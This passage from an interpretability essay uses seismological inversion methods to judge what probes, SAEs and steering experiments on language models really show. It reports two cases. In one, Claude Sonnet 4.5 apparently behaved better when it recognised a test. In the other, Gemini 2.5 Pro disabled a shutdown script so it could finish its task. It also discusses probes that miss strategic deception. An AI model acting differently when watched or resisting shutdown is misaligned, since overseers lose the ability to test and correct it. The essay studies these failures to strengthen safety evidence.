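| 400–1,000 km | Under 5% |
| 750–1,150 km | 31.8% |
| 850–1,000 km | 50.1% |
| 1,300–1,600 km | 6.1% |

Cutting the connection between 850 and 1,000 km made no difference to the fit. The data therefore allow a gap there but don't show that one exists. Brandt and Grand conclude that the deep structure rises to a depth of at least 1,150 km and that the upper structure continues below the transition zone, which ends at about 660 km. They reject a gap at those depths based on the results of 7.3 and 6.1 per cent, although neither is below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

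A thin block is easier to forbid than a thick one because the surrounding rock can account for the missing delay. But thickness can't be the whole explanation, because a block of the same thickness between 1,150 and 1,300 km gave lower results. The result for 850 to 1,000 km also stayed above 45 per cent with all five smoothing settings, so it doesn't depend on one choice of smoothing.

The test has less drastic versions. *Resolution of regional seismic models*, a study of the mantle beneath Iceland, describes squeezing experiments, in which researchers try to force an anomaly into a particular shape while still satisfying the data. An interpretability researcher could similarly restrict a feature to one layer and check whether the explanation still fits.

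For a probe, forced exclusion means fitting again with no weight along a chosen direction $u$:

$$\min_{\beta} L(\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top \beta = 0 .$$

If accuracy on new sentences stays the same, the data don't require the probe to use $u$. For an SAE, the researcher would have to retrain with the suspected direction kept out of the dictionary, because the other entries can't adjust when one is deleted after training. Training runs with different seeds would show how much the score varies from seed to seed.

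Ablation tests whether the behaviour changes when a researcher removes a component from the network, whereas forced exclusion tests whether the existing measurements could be explained without that component.

### Predicting interventions the readout has not seen

A held-out intervention is a change to the network that the researcher did not use to build the readout. It provides new evidence only if the rival explanations predict different results. For example, pushing heads 1 and 3 up together distinguishes (3, 0, 0) from (0, 3, −3), because the first predicts a rise of 3 and the second a fall of 3.

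Erramilli uses such predictions to decide how much detail a map of component effects needs. A map's calibration dimension is the number of fitted corrections it needs to reach an acceptable error. It is zero if the original map needs no correction, and one if multiplying every effect by the same number is enough.

In Erramilli's small transformer, correcting the gradient estimates with a single multiplier raised the average $R^2$ for the larger pushes from 0.818 to 0.960, so most of the error in the estimates was in their scale. When Erramilli fitted the multiplier on two batches of sequences and tested it on a third, the average $R^2$ was 0.959. A sparse method that estimated the effects afresh from larger pushes reached 0.969, so the multiplier missed a small part of the error.

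A multiplier was not enough for GPT-2 small. In the sentences about Alice and Bob, three main heads and eight backup heads produce Bob's name, while two more heads suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Averaged over eight types of prompt, removing the two suppressing heads raised Bob's lead over Alice by 2.270, and removing the three main heads lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were independent, removing all five heads would raise the lead by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, because the suppressing heads have little to suppress once the main heads are gone.

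Erramilli then removed 239 different combinations of heads and tried to predict the change in Bob's lead. The additive model gave each group its own curve, $g$, based on the number of heads removed from it. The next model added one interaction term:

$$\hat\Delta = g_{\text{main}}(n_m) + g_{\text{backup}}(n_b) + g_{\text{suppress}}(n_s) + \gamma\, \frac{n_m}{3}\, \frac{n_s}{2} ,$$

where $n_m$, $n_b$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of main, backup and suppressing heads removed, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the interaction.

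| Model | $R^2$ on held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| No interactions | 0.752 |
| Main × backup | 0.774 |
| Main × suppressing | 0.887 |
| Backup × suppressing | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.907 |

This is also a forced exclusion, because the first model excludes interactions and fits clearly worse. Erramilli divided the combinations into training and test sets in 200 different ways, and the main–suppressing term gave an improvement in all of them.

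The choice of held-out interventions affects which interactions seem important. Removing the backup heads does about four times as much damage once all the main heads are gone, but the main–backup term improved the predictions very little because few of the tested combinations removed nearly all of both groups. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a whole mechanism fails should test that case directly. The prediction test also used only one type of prompt, and its held-out combinations were of the same kind as those used for fitting.

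On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the simpler map was good enough. Erramilli measured how strongly the model preferred the opening words of a refusal to those of a compliant answer, while pushing its activations along eight directions, each at a different layer. The simpler map, an additive one with 20 parameters, reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.983. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions barely changed $R^2$, to 0.984, and made the average absolute error 0.29 per cent worse. The 95 per cent interval for the change in error ran from 3.56 per cent worse to 5.65 per cent better. Erramilli had set 5 per cent in advance as the smallest improvement that would matter, so the result supports keeping the simpler map but doesn't prove that the pairs have no effect.

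The test used new prompts, new combinations of directions and a push size of 0.75. That size lies between the two used for fitting, 0.5 and 1.0, so the result is little evidence about pushes of size 2.

### Why good prediction leaves the mechanism open

Held-out interventions can also catch a false component. In one of Erramilli's planted tests, a component with no effect followed the same on-and-off pattern as a real one in all the training masks. The two explained the data equally well until new masks separated them. But if two components always change together in the held-out masks as well, the predictions can be perfect even when the chosen component is wrong.

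Two descriptions in different bases can also make identical predictions. This happened with Erramilli's compiled detector once the restricted basis included pair terms. When it happens, we can't tell from their predictions which description gives the network's real units, if it has any.

Averaging over prompts creates another ambiguity. Suppose head 1 has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the rest, while head 2 does the reverse. An average map gives each head an effect of 1. It correctly predicts the average response to any combination of pushes, but it describes neither mechanism, and when only one head is pushed, it is wrong on every prompt.

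Successful control is no better as proof. Erramilli tested this with a small transformer trained on sequences from two independent hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences which symbol appears next. The researcher can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far, and so knows what an ideal observer would believe about both processes. Erramilli wanted to steer one of these beliefs. The steering should have left the other, a nuisance state, unchanged.

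Better readouts did give better control. Erramilli used ten estimates of the target belief to guide the same steering system, and the less accurate ones generally left larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In another test, Erramilli deliberately mixed the two beliefs in both the readout and the steering direction. The target's mean squared error fell from 25.02 without steering to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with exact knowledge of the target belief. But movement of the nuisance state rose from 0.037 to 0.079, a side effect that measuring only the target would have missed.

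Erramilli changed the readout and the steering direction together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the unwanted movement. The test still shows that an intervention can work well without isolating the intended state. A researcher who steers a model away from refusing, for example, should also measure abilities unrelated to refusal.

A less accurate readout is sometimes more useful. In some of Erramilli's tests, a linear probe gave slightly better control than the exact belief, probably because the steering acts on the network's own version of the belief, which the probe matches more closely.

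### When usefulness is enough

Many researchers don't need a unique mechanism, because they want a tool that works. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (1 December 2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the position in full, recommends judging methods by their success on "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probes before complicated ones.

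The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. In 2024 they measured progress mainly by how well SAEs reconstructed activations using few active entries, but they found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

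Their main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had recorded no misbehaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about how the model used it.

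This was enough to show that the original tests had missed something, because the researchers could read the misbehaviour in the model's outputs. It is less clear that the model would misbehave 8 per cent of the time if it didn't suspect a test. That requires the subtraction to remove the suspicion and change nothing else relevant, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that side effects are a central difficulty. A useful control would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether misbehaviour also rises.

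Another of the team's cases needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown did, the model always complied. This supports the confusion hypothesis, although a firmer order might also have overridden some other motive. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out, a prediction like the one tested here can itself be a proxy task, so the pragmatic position has much in common with the use of held-out interventions.

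Usefulness is a sufficient standard when the researcher can count a tool's errors on cases like those it will be used on. For example, people can check a sample of the decisions made by a probe that flags abusive messages. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that success at moving a metric tends to replace understanding as the goal. That need not matter for the abuse probe, because the metric is what people care about.

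A safety claim needs more when the important cases are missing from the test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie. It could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception completely. This is especially serious for a claim that something is absent. Suppose a probe flags none of 10,000 independent conversations. The 95 per cent upper limit on the share of deceptive conversations is then about

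$$\frac{3}{10{,}000\, s} ,$$

where $s$ is the share of deceptive conversations that the probe would catch. If $s$ is 0.9, the limit is 0.03 per cent. If $s$ is 0.1, it is 0.3 per cent, and if $s$ is zero, the silence of the probe gives no limit at all. The 10,000 conversations can't reveal $s$. It has to come from recovery tests with the kind of deception that the claim is about, and researchers may not know how to produce that kind.

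Claims that a developer has removed a dangerous behaviour also need stronger evidence, because a second mechanism could bring the behaviour back in a different context. Claims about future models do too, because those models may not share the correlations that made a readout useful on current ones.

### A one-page report

Sorting each statement by its source makes the evidence from these tests easier to use. A statement is required by the data if, under the stated assumptions, it holds in every explanation that fits acceptably. It is allowed by the data if it holds in only some of these explanations. It is supplied by the method if it appears in the readout because of the label, the basis or the regularisation. A statement supplied by the method may still be true, but the readout isn't evidence for it.

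In the three-head example, the effects of heads 1 and 3 must differ by 3 to fit the data. The data are also consistent with only head 1 having an effect. The answer (2, 1, −1) comes from the preference for a small sum of squares.

The following form, a proposal based on seismologists' practice rather than a published standard, applies this to a hypothetical deception probe. The researcher trained the probe on 2,000 answers, half of them lies the model was instructed to tell and half honest answers to ordinary prompts. The researcher also found one direction for lying and another for being instructed to lie, using separate prompts in which only one of the two occurred.

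| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "The probe detects when the model is deceiving the user." |
| Quantity measured | Accuracy in separating lies told on instruction from honest answers |
| Forward model | The label is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activation entries at layer 20, plus an error |
| Undetermined | At least 2,096 directions of the probe vector; whether the probe reads the lie or the instruction |
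| Regularisation | Five damping factors give 95–96% accuracy, but probe vectors up to 40 degrees apart |
| Recovery test, on models trained to deceive | Flags 90% of lies told on instruction, 30% of other lies and 2% of ordinary honest answers |
| Null test | 96% accuracy in the trained network; 68–74% in 20 random networks |
| Filtering | A rule that reads only the lie and a rule that reads only the instruction give the same fitted probe |
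| Forced exclusion | 95% accuracy without the lie direction, 95% without the instruction direction, 72% without both |
| Held-out intervention | Subtracting the probe direction cuts lies told on instruction from 80% to 35% and other lies from 40% to 38% |
| Unrelated ability | The same subtraction cuts accuracy in arithmetic from 90% to 84% |

| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Required by the data | On new prompts of the training kind, the probe separates lies told on instruction from honest answers with 96% accuracy |
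| Required by the data | High accuracy depends on the lie direction or the instruction direction |
| Required by the data | Subtracting the probe direction reduces lies told on instruction, but also affects arithmetic |
| Allowed by the data | The model has a general representation of deception, and the probe reads part of it |
| Allowed by the data | The model represents lies and instructions to lie separately, and the probe mixes the two |
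| Supplied by the method | The name "deception", which comes from the training labels |
| Supplied by the method | The idea that deception has one fixed direction, which comes from using a linear probe |
| Supplied by the method | Zero weight in the directions that the training answers don't constrain, which comes from the damping |

| Conclusion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revised claim | "At layer 20, a linear probe detects most lies that a prompt tells this model to tell. It misses most other lies." |
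| Suitable use | Choosing conversations for people to review when users may be telling the model to lie |
| Unsuitable use | Showing that the model doesn't deceive anyone, or removing deception by editing this direction |
| Next experiment | Retrain the probe with honest answers that follow an instruction to lie, and with lies that follow no instruction |
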